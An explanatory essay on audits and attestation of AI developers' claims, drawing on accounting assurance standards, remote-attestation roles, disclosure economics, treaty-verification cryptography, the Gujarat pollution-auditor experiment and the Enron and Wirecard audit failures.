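# Third-party audits and attestation of AI systems: must the other side be able to check?

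## What are audits and attestations, and who relies on them?

In an audit, someone examines a claim or practice against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An attestation is a signed statement in which someone other than the claimant confirms that they have checked a claim. Both have long been used in accounting, product safety and trade. Companies, governments and researchers now apply them to claims about artificial intelligence, such as how safe a model is, how much computing power went into training it, or how much text a customer paid to process.

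Suppose an AI company announces that it tested its new model for the ability to help with cyberattacks, and that the model passed. The company is the claimant, and an outside firm that examines the tests is the auditor. A counterparty is someone on the other side of a deal, rule or treaty who bears the loss if the claim is false, such as a bank that buys access to the model because of the announcement, or a rival that agreed to run the same tests if everyone else did. A regulator has to decide whether the release was lawful, and the release affects members of the public even though they signed no agreement. Anyone who acts on the claim or on the audit is a relying party.

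The parties that rely on an audit want different things from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, lists these parties as users, policymakers, investors and insurers. A business without safety specialists wants to use someone else's assessment instead of carrying out its own. An insurer needs comparable figures on risk before it can price a policy. A firm that fears a negligence suit wants a record that it took reasonable care. A pass is of little use to any of them unless they know who the auditors were and what criteria they used.

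### First-, second- and third-party checks

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for testing and certification, sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the thing being checked. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, a consumer group or a regulator acting for the public. A third-party check comes from someone independent of the provider who has no such interest. An audit by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control.

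Farley and Lansang (2025) point out in *AI Auditing* that first-party checks have advantages, because internal auditors are close to the algorithms, can question the engineers and raise few worries about trade secrets. They cite Amazon, where an internal review in 2015 halted a résumé-screening system that discriminated. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine how AI developers might make such reviews a permanent part of the organisation. But Farley and Lansang warn that where no outside standard exists, a company can choose criteria that its system already meets and then announce that it passed.

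Writers on AI do not all use "third-party" in the ISO/IEC sense. Farley and Lansang reserve it for researchers who examine a system without the company's knowledge or approval, and they call hired outsiders "external auditors". ISO/IEC's definition covers both groups if they are independent and have no interest in the system as users. Government testers are harder to classify. Brundage and colleagues count pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart as third-party assessment, while ISO/IEC counts regulators who protect the public as second parties. The tester's incentive matters more than the label, because a second party loses something if a false claim goes undetected, while a hired third party mainly risks its reputation and may want to be hired again.

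### Audits, tests, standards and certificates

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps of attestation in order. First, someone states the requirements, often in a standard. Someone then examines the object, collects evidence, and decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirements. The attestation comes after this decision, and later checks, called surveillance, keep it current.

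In their example, a standard might set the pressure that a water pipe must withstand and describe a method for finding out whether it does. The test applies that method to a sample and records the result. The result can be evidence for an attestation, but the test does not include one. An audit is usually broader. The auditor gathers evidence relevant to the requirements, which may include test results, records and interviews, and judges how far the organisation or product meets them. Somebody has to set those requirements before the audit starts.

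A certificate is an attestation by a third party, according to the ISO/IEC definition reproduced in Gaia-X's *Certification*. A company's attestation to its own product is called a "declaration", so a company's announcement that its model passed is a declaration until someone else attests to it. Even a certificate does not by itself carry any contractual or legal guarantee, according to the ISO/IEC note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*.

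A passing result covers only what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe but relies on a standard that covers the cord and not the heating element. Similarly, a cyberattack test doesn't address the main concern of a buyer who worries that someone will steal the model.

ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming that a claim about past events or results is true, such as "The model passed our tests in March." They use "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, such as "The model is safe for your hospital." Customers usually care about the second kind of claim.

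### Attestation in accounting and in computing

Accountants and computer engineers mean different things by attestation. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015) is the national edition of an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results. Every engagement under it has at least three parties. The responsible party is responsible for the matter being examined. The practitioner, an outside accountant or other expert, gathers evidence and reports a conclusion. The intended users make decisions using that conclusion. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party or an intended user, but the responsible party may hire the practitioner, so a company can commission an audit of its own claim.

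In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner, often the company, does the measuring, and the practitioner judges whether the resulting statement is free of material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. For the cyberattack claim, the auditor would review the company's own test results in an attestation engagement, or run fresh tests in a direct one. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot between Google DeepMind and the auditing organisation AVERI that is closer to a direct engagement. The evaluator brought its own questions, and DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

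The standard also allows two strengths of conclusion, called reasonable assurance and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states positively that "in our opinion" the company's statement is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, perhaps examining fewer items and relying more on questions to staff, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The conclusion is then worded negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is not fairly stated. A hurried reader could take either conclusion for a pass. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Practitioners do not usually quantify the level of assurance they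 reach. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

In computing, attestation starts with a machine's report about itself. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an informational Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how one computer can decide whether to trust another. The attester, typically a device, produces evidence about its own state, such as signed measurements of its software. The verifier compares this evidence with known good values and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on that result. For instance, a bank's server might refuse to deal with a machine that the verifier has not found to be in a good state.

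The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and presents it wherever it is needed, as a citizen shows a passport at a border. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, as an employer contacts an applicant's former school.

A compromised machine could misreport its condition, so the chain of measurements begins in a part that malicious code cannot easily change. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that starts the machine, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system before starting it. Someone, typically the manufacturer, must still vouch for the bottom layer. With this kind of remote attestation, whoever checks the machine has to trust the chip maker instead of the machine's owner.

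The vocabularies collide on one word. In accounting, the outsider does the attesting; in RFC 9334, the "attester" is the thing under examination. The three roles nonetheless line up:

| Role | In the cyberattack example | Accounting | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party under examination | AI company | Responsible party | Attester |
| Party that checks | Outside auditor | Practitioner | Verifier |
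| Party that acts on the result | Bank, regulator, insurer | Intended user | Relying party |

Definitions of attestation differ on whether one party may hold two roles at once. An accountant cannot be an intended user of the accountant's own report, but Birkholz and colleagues allow the relying party and the verifier to be the same machine, in which case the machine that depends on the answer also checks it. Cryptographers often use only two roles, a prover who must show that a claim is true and a verifier who checks it.

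### The counting layer

Many claims about AI are about quantity, and each depends on a counting layer, the system that records how much of something a company or customer used. Three kinds of count come up repeatedly.

- Tokens billed. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and providers commonly charge by the token. At a price of $10 per million, a count of 2 million produces a bill of $20. The provider's own servers do the counting.
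- Chips owned. A company or a state may declare how many AI processors it holds, and the declaration rests on an inventory of serial numbers and locations.
- Computing operations used. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), the training run consumes roughly 10²⁵ operations. Brundage and colleagues use a training compute figure as their example of a claim to verify.

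In each case the arithmetic is easy and the inputs are the difficult part. An inventory can be accurate in every line and still leave out a warehouse, so the accounting standard counts omissions as misstatements. Under the standard, a practitioner giving limited assurance must consider the process that produced the figure, and one giving reasonable assurance must also evaluate the relevant internal controls and establish that the company put them in place. An auditor who only adds up the provider's token records again has not checked the system that counted the tokens.

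### Hashes and digital signatures

Cryptography lets people detect later changes to a record. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, the smallest edit gives a completely different one, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. Under the widely used function SHA-256, the word "hello" has a hash that begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A company can publish the hash of its test report today and show the report to an auditor next year, and the auditor can recompute the hash to confirm that the report has not changed. The hash of a long report does not reveal its contents, but anyone can identify a bare "yes" or "no" by hashing both words and comparing, so careful users mix in a random string before hashing.

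A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret, called a private key. The signer publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, one of the older methods, the public key could be (33, 3) and the private key 7. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the signer computes 4⁷, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by computing 16³ and dividing by 33, which leaves 4, the hash of the message. If someone changes "failed" to "passed" in the message, the hash changes and the check fails. Forging a signature is easy in this example because 33 is 3 × 11 and the private key can be worked out from those factors, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

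A valid signature shows which key signed a message and that the message has not changed since. It is not evidence that the message is true, and the reader still needs a trustworthy way to learn whose key it is. A signature method can also become less secure over time as people find weaknesses in it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer family of methods, are unaffected. An attestation that must remain reliable for years is safer with a post-quantum signature.

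### Five degrees of openness

Some parties to a claim can be much better able to check it than others. Most cases involving AI fit one of five arrangements, which range from the most closed to the most open.

1. Only the company can check. The outside world receives a declaration.
2. One chosen auditor checks and publishes a verdict. Relying parties see the conclusion and perhaps a summary, and have to trust the auditor for the rest.
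3. A supervisor can also inspect the auditor's evidence. The accounting standard makes this practicable, since practitioners must keep a file from which an experienced colleague with no connection to the job could follow the procedures, the evidence and the main judgments. Brundage and colleagues want a supervisor of this kind for AI, an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation.
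4. Each counterparty can check. The bank, the rival or the other state runs the verification itself, or inspects the evidence, without relying on a checker that somebody else picked.
5. Anyone can check. A published hash with a published file works this way, as does a signature with a public key.

The last two make up open verification, which does not require exposing everything to everyone. Secure enclaves (protected parts of a processor) and zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else) are meant to let outsiders check a claim about material they never see.

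A single audit can combine several degrees. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A regulator who reads the full report knows more than the public but may not have seen the auditor's working papers, which the third degree requires. Audit criteria can also be withheld from the public. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the US government did not plan to publish its method for vetting advanced models before release, and that only selected companies would know the details. Under the accounting standard, a practitioner should normally decline an assurance engagement unless the intended users will have access to the criteria. If the public is among the intended users, a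 pass under an unpublished framework does not meet that condition.

How many people can examine a system is also separate from how much they can learn about it. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but outsiders learn little that way about its training or about models the company uses only internally. An auditor with access to staff, records and the model's internals may learn a great deal but be unable to show any of it to the people who bear the loss.

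## Why is a check that only one side can run worth little to the other?

Suppose the auditor in the cyberattack example works carefully and concludes that the company's announcement is true, but may not show anyone the evidence. The bank that buys access to the model must then decide how much the auditor's word adds to the company's. Economists have studied such problems since 1970, mostly without auditors in mind.

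### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars as an example. The owner knows whether a car is good but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

In the article's numerical version, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. The same happens at every price p, because the cars on offer are worth at most ¾p to buyers, and so no cars are sold. Akerlof concludes that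 the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business that never takes place as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

An AI company that spends heavily on safety has much the same problem as someone selling a good used car. If customers cannot tell its model from a careless rival's, they will pay the same for both.

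Akerlof lists several institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A certifier can also help, but only if it is credible. In the article's example, employers do not trust a school's diplomas, so even its able students cannot prove their ability. Hiring an auditor can have the same result, because the customer who could not judge the company now has to judge the auditor.

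### Claims that the listener cannot check

When a company's interests differ from its customers', they can learn only so much from claims they cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed speaker and a listener who want different things. The speaker can send any message without direct penalty, and the listener cannot check it, which economists call cheap talk. The paper proves that the speaker reveals only a rough category, never the exact value. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in one of the proofs, and the theorem stands.

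In a textbook version of the model, a company knows how safe its system is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator, who considers every score equally likely, wants to grant the company a degree of freedom equal to its score, and the company wants 0.1 more than that. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to its score, so exact figures are not credible. The company can still credibly report whether its score is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The regulator then grants 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. A company that scores exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both grants, so it gains nothing by misreporting, and companies on either side of 0.3 do best by telling the truth. If the company wants 0.25 more than its score, even this rough report is not credible and the regulator learns nothing. The same is true if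 the company wants as much freedom as possible whatever its score, which is probably closer to how most sellers behave.

### Claims that the listener can check

Disclosure works very differently when the listener can check what the speaker discloses. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom analysed a salesman who may withhold information but cannot lie about what he reveals, and found that buyers assume the worst about anything he withholds. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

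Suppose ten companies each have a different whole-number safety score from 1 to 10, and any of them can prove its score to customers. If all ten kept quiet, customers would assume the average, 5.5, so the companies with 6 or more would disclose. The average among the silent companies would fall to 3, so those with 4 and 5 would disclose. Then the company with 3 would disclose, and then the one with 2. Only the company with 1 would stay silent, and customers could work out its score.

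This argument works only if customers know that every company has a score and companies can disclose their scores without much expense or harm. A company that never ran the test can stay silent without looking bad, and so can one whose proof would give away trade secrets. Customers must also be able to check the score. If only a chosen auditor can check it, "we scored 9" lies somewhere between Milgrom's case and cheap talk, and its value depends on how much customers trust the auditor.

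An interested party that reports its results with complete honesty can still influence the judgment by choosing the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation but may decide how to investigate. The judge starts out 30% sure that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. To win the most convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent, despite knowing exactly how the investigation worked. A company that chooses its own safety tests can do something similar.

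### How much a pass should change a bank's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a pass should raise the bank's confidence in a company. Suppose the bank thinks a company is 70% likely to be honest. Honest companies always pass, and a sound auditor catches 60% of cheats. Out of 100 such companies, the 70 honest ones pass, and so do 12 of the 30 cheats. A pass therefore raises the probability that the company is honest from 70% to 70/82, or about 85%.

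Now suppose the bank cannot see the auditor's work and thinks there is a 50% chance that this auditor passes everyone, perhaps for fear of losing clients. A cheat's chance of passing rises from 40% to 70%, the average of 40% and 100%. On average 21 of the 30 cheats pass, and a pass raises the bank's belief only to 70/91, or about 77%. If the bank is certain that the auditor passes everyone, a pass leaves its belief at its starting point of 70%.

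If c is the probability that the auditor passes everyone, the bank's belief after a pass is

0.70 ÷ (0.82 + 0.18c).

A bank that must be 80% sure before it signs can accept a c of at most about 31%. An honest company with an honest auditor still loses the contract if the bank has too much doubt, so honest companies also have a reason to want a check that the bank can see.

Having the same auditor repeat the work gives the bank only limited further assurance. Suppose that each repeat by a sound auditor catches 60% of the remaining cheats, so that eventually none get past it. With c at 50%, there is still an even chance that the auditor passes every cheat however often it looks, so the bank's belief can never rise above 70/85, or about 82%. If the company instead passes one audit and then one independent check by the bank, which also catches 60% of cheats, the bank's belief rises to 89%.

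A pass is also worth less if the company can hide its failures. If a company can hire three sound, honest auditors and publish only the passes, a cheat has a 78% chance of getting at least one pass, and a published pass leaves the bank only about 75% sure that the company is honest.

Arms control raises the same difficulty because a state often cannot tell whether its treaty partner is honest. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) used a simple model to study how well a verification system performs in that situation.

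### Knowing something and being able to prove it

Contract theorists distinguish between what the parties to a contract can observe and what they can verify, meaning prove to a court. A film studio may see that a script is poor but be unable to prove it to a judge. A contract that promises a bonus for "a good script" is hard to enforce, so the studio will probably tie payment to something cruder, such as the delivery date.

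The bank in the example has observed nothing itself. But a party that runs its own check and is certain of the result also has a problem if it cannot convince anyone else. American cryptographers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they designed equipment to monitor Soviet nuclear tests.

### A sensor on the other side's soil

Gustavus Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, planned seismic stations to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying a proposed ban on all nuclear weapons tests. The Soviet Union would host the stations and the United States would monitor the data. Engineers could protect each sensor fairly well by sealing it in a steel tube and burying it in concrete, where it would register most attempts at tampering. The data were harder to protect because they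 had to cross Soviet territory, where the host could alter or replace them.

The Americans needed to be sure that the Soviets could not replace the record of an explosion with the record of a quiet day. The Soviets needed to read everything the station sent, so that the Americans could not use it to send information the treaty did not cover. Encrypting the data would have satisfied only the Americans. According to Simmons, this was apparently the first application that needed authentication without secrecy.

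#### A shared secret key

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted and add a short tag, computed from the whole message with a secret key. Cryptographers now call such a tag a message authentication code. In a toy version, the tag could be the remainder after multiplying the reading by the key and dividing by 101. With a key of 37, a reading of 52 gets the tag 5. A host who wants to change the reading without knowing the key has to guess the new tag. (Real codes are much more complicated, because here anyone who sees one reading and its tag can work out the key.)

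The Soviets could read the data at once, but they could not recompute the tag and confirm that it hid no message until the Americans gave them the key. To shorten the wait, the station could use a new key for each block of data, and the Americans could release each key after little more than the time of a satellite round trip. Until each key arrived, the Soviets still ran a greater risk of being cheated than the Americans did.

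The more serious weakness was that anyone who can check a tag with a shared key can also forge one. An American who knows the key is 37 can work out that a reading of 80 needs the tag 31, and the resulting record looks exactly like one from the sensor. If the Americans announced that the station had recorded an explosion, the Soviets could reply that the Americans had made up the record, and no third party could tell who was right.

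Simmons points out that it does not matter whether others can run the check if the monitor intends to respond alone. When the United States resumed atmospheric nuclear tests in 1962, after the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium the year before, it needed only to convince itself. Whether others can check matters a great deal if the monitor wants the United Nations or its allies to act.

#### Public-key signatures

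Public-key cryptography, which researchers first described openly a few years after the 1972 design, lets someone check a signature without being able to produce one. If the station signed its data this way, the Americans, the Soviets and any third country could all check the signature. The Soviets could also read the data as they came out, and could hold them back briefly until they had finished checking them.

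This solved the problem of reading but not yet the problem of disputes. In the first public-key design, the Americans installed the private key in the borehole and therefore knew it, so they could still forge a record and the Soviets could still disown a genuine one.

The final design used a chain of signatures. The host, the monitor and at least one arbiter would each build their own signing unit, keep its private key secret and share the public key with everyone. The data would pass through all the units in turn. Nobody could forge a record without all the private keys. If the host published its private key to claim that anyone might have signed an incriminating record, the other signatures would still authenticate the record. If all the other parties conspired against the monitor, it would still know which records were genuine, though it could no longer prove this to outsiders.

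| Design | Can the host read what is sent? | Who can check it? | Who could forge it? | Can an outsider settle a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secret key | The data at once, the tag only later | The monitor, and later the host | The monitor | No |
| One signature, with the monitor's key | Yes | Everyone | The monitor | No |
| Chain of signatures | Yes | Everyone | Only all parties together | Yes |

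*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) presents the result of nearly two decades of work, a way of verifying treaty compliance in which each participant "need only trust the part of the whole which he ...", even if every party assumes that the others are deceitful.

#### Why the host must be able to read the data

The Soviets had reason to demand to read everything, because even a very small hidden message can do serious harm. Under President Carter, the United States considered moving 100 missiles around 1,000 silos so that the Soviets would not know which ones to attack. To prove that there were only 100 missiles, each silo would contain a Soviet sensor that sent a signed report of whether the silo was full. The Americans would shuffle the sensors before installing them, so that a report would not reveal which silo it came from.

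Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos. Some signature methods use a new random number for each signature, so a device can keep trying random numbers, about a thousand on average, until ten agreed bits of the signature match a silo's number. The Americans, as hosts, would have seen a valid signature and nothing unusual, while the Soviets collected a list of targets. The United States never carried out the plan. One remedy is a signature method that involves no random choice, so the signer has no way to hide extra bits in the signature.

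Later designs kept much of this approach. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key methods where many states monitor a treaty together. The sensors in Brotz's *CoCIM Data Authentication* (2019) sign their data at the source, number every message so that a missing one is noticeable, and destroy the private key if they detect tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes equipment for AI data centres that lets the inspected side observe everything that goes to the inspector.

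### When a closed check is still informative

People constantly rely on closed checks, often with good reason. Airline passengers, for instance, rely on engine inspections they cannot do themselves. In the Bayesian example, a closed check is worth almost as much as an open one if the bank has reason to believe c is low.

One reason to trust an auditor's report without being able to check it is that the auditor has a lot to lose. Suppose a false pass would bring an auditor $1 million in extra business, and there is a 5% chance that someone exposes it. The auditor does better by being honest if exposure would cost it more than $20 million. Legal penalties and the loss of future clients can add to that cost. A small firm that depends on one large client may not have $20 million to lose, and a fine it cannot pay will not deter it much. Field experiments have tested how much the way auditors are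 hired and paid changes what they report.

Repeated dealings can also make unverifiable statements credible. In *Relational Communication*, Kolotilin and Li (2019) studied an informed sender and an uninformed receiver who meet repeatedly and can make voluntary payments to each other. They found that full disclosure by the sender can always be sustained, but that when the receiver's decisions respond strongly to information, the two sides do better if the sender leaves some of it vague.

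Penalties and lost business deter an auditor only if somebody finds out the truth. Akerlof's brand names work because customers can tell when a hamburger is bad and avoid the chain. A claim that an AI system will not help cause a rare disaster may go untested for years. If the chance of exposure is 0.1% instead of 5%, the auditor in the example must stand to lose more than $1 billion. Closed audits are therefore most believable where accidents, courts or whistleblowers are likely to reveal a false report later.

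An auditor can also earn trust by failing clients in public. In the simple model, one failed client proves that the auditor does not pass everyone, so c drops to zero. But real auditors could fail small clients and pass large ones, so the bank should look at which clients failed.

A closed check may be better than an open one, because an auditor on the inside can see more. Suppose a sound auditor with full access catches 90% of cheats, but the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that this auditor passes everyone. The bank could instead run its own test from outside, which catches only 40%. A pass from the auditor raises the bank's belief that there was no cheating to 89%, while a pass on its own test raises it to about 80%. If it can have only one check, the bank should choose the auditor unless it thinks the chance that the auditor passes everyone is above roughly 56%. Those who argue for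 open verification have to show either that outsiders can check enough to make up for what they cannot see, or that the two kinds of check can be combined.

### What an open check cannot show

If the bank runs the sound auditor's original test itself, it no longer has to trust the auditor, but the test still misses 40% of cheats. The bank ends up 85% sure, the same as if an auditor it trusted had run the test.

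The chain of signatures has a similar limit. The 1988 paper assumes that the sensor works and that cheating can happen only through the data. Signatures cannot show whether the sensor is in the right place, whether it can register a small explosion, or whether a genuine tremor was a bomb or an earthquake. Similarly, a bank could rerun a company's cyberattack tests, confirm every result, and still learn little about what skilled attackers would do with the model.

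The parties must also agree on how much evidence is enough. In a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass wrote that verification serves to deter violations through the threat of discovery and to build confidence by demonstrating compliance. He found no general answer to how much verification either purpose needs, and left that to negotiation over each agreement.

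## When have closed audits in other industries been truthful and useful?

How much to trust a closed audit depends on how often auditors pass clients who should fail. Measuring this requires repeating the auditors' work and comparing the results. Four economists did this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler chimneys, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000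 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly chose about half of the eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for a new system. Of the 473 plants in the study, 233 came under the new system and 240 stayed with the old one. The new system made four changes:

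- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Pay from a central pool.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever it reported.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

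Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. The auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the colleges found 59% of the plants above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, while the colleges' figures were widely spread and some were much lower than any the auditors had reported, so the auditors seem to have written down a passing number instead of measuring.

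| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Reported passes that were genuine | about 66% | about 92% |

The last row applies the bank's reasoning from the previous section. Under the old system, about 56% of readings were actually within the limits, but auditors reported about 85% as passes. If they never failed a reading that should have passed, 56 out of every 85 passes were correct. The regulator could therefore learn a little from a pass even under the old system.

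Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This is probably because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than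 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They also could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new system got all of them. But reported pollution at those plants jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also thought the changes depended on each other. For example, a flat fee alone would have left plants free to shop for a lenient auditor, and without back-checks, auditors would probably have kept the higher pay without reporting more accurately.

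The blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was a straw man. It argued that nobody should need an expensive experiment to learn that auditors do worse when the firms they audit choose and pay them, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. It is fair to say the result was unsurprising, but the objection matters less for AI, where companies still largely decide who examines them and on what terms.

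Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the plants nor the regulator's officials could pick them. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

The experiment made audits more truthful without opening them to everyone, by adding a second checker who repeated one reading in five. That is enough to make frequent lying risky. If the checker picks readings independently, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has an 89% chance that at least one will be checked again. The regulator still had to trust the colleges, and the researchers warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

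### When large auditors failed

Two of the best-known failures in financial auditing involved some of the world's largest audit firms, even though an auditor with a valuable reputation should be harder to corrupt than a small firm in a crowded market.

Enron, an American energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, shortly after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by a total of more than half a billion dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators began examining the company, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had stopped auditing public companies years earlier.

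Enron's fees were roughly half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a false report than to gain. But the partners in charge of the Enron account depended on keeping that client for much of their own standing. Calculating what an auditor stands to lose can therefore be misleading if the firm is treated as a single person.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 when it acknowledged that €1.9 billion of its recorded cash probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard without confirming directly with the bank that supposedly held much of the cash. The newspaper's reporters had questioned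 Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In 2019 the German financial regulator responded to their work by filing a criminal complaint against two of them.

A second audit helped end the fraud at Wirecard. The company hired KPMG to answer the newspaper's allegations, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the cash balances. Investors could not have checked the balances themselves, because a bank doesn't discuss a client's account with strangers. EY had access that investors lacked but did not use it well.

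Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the companies they rate pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

### What changed when a public board began to inspect auditors

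Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wanted the law to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. The main change was that the PCAOB could now examine the auditors' evidence.

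The board's inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They visit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. The board publishes a report on each firm without naming the clients whose audits it reviewed. Investors can see how often a firm's work fell short, but they cannot read the working papers.

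Foreign auditors offer a better comparison than American ones for judging whether this made a difference, because the law applied to all American auditors. The board must also inspect foreign auditors whose clients' securities trade in the United States, and it began doing so in 2005, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors in different countries worked under the same American rules, but only some of them had to expect an inspection. This is probably the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether a second checker matters.

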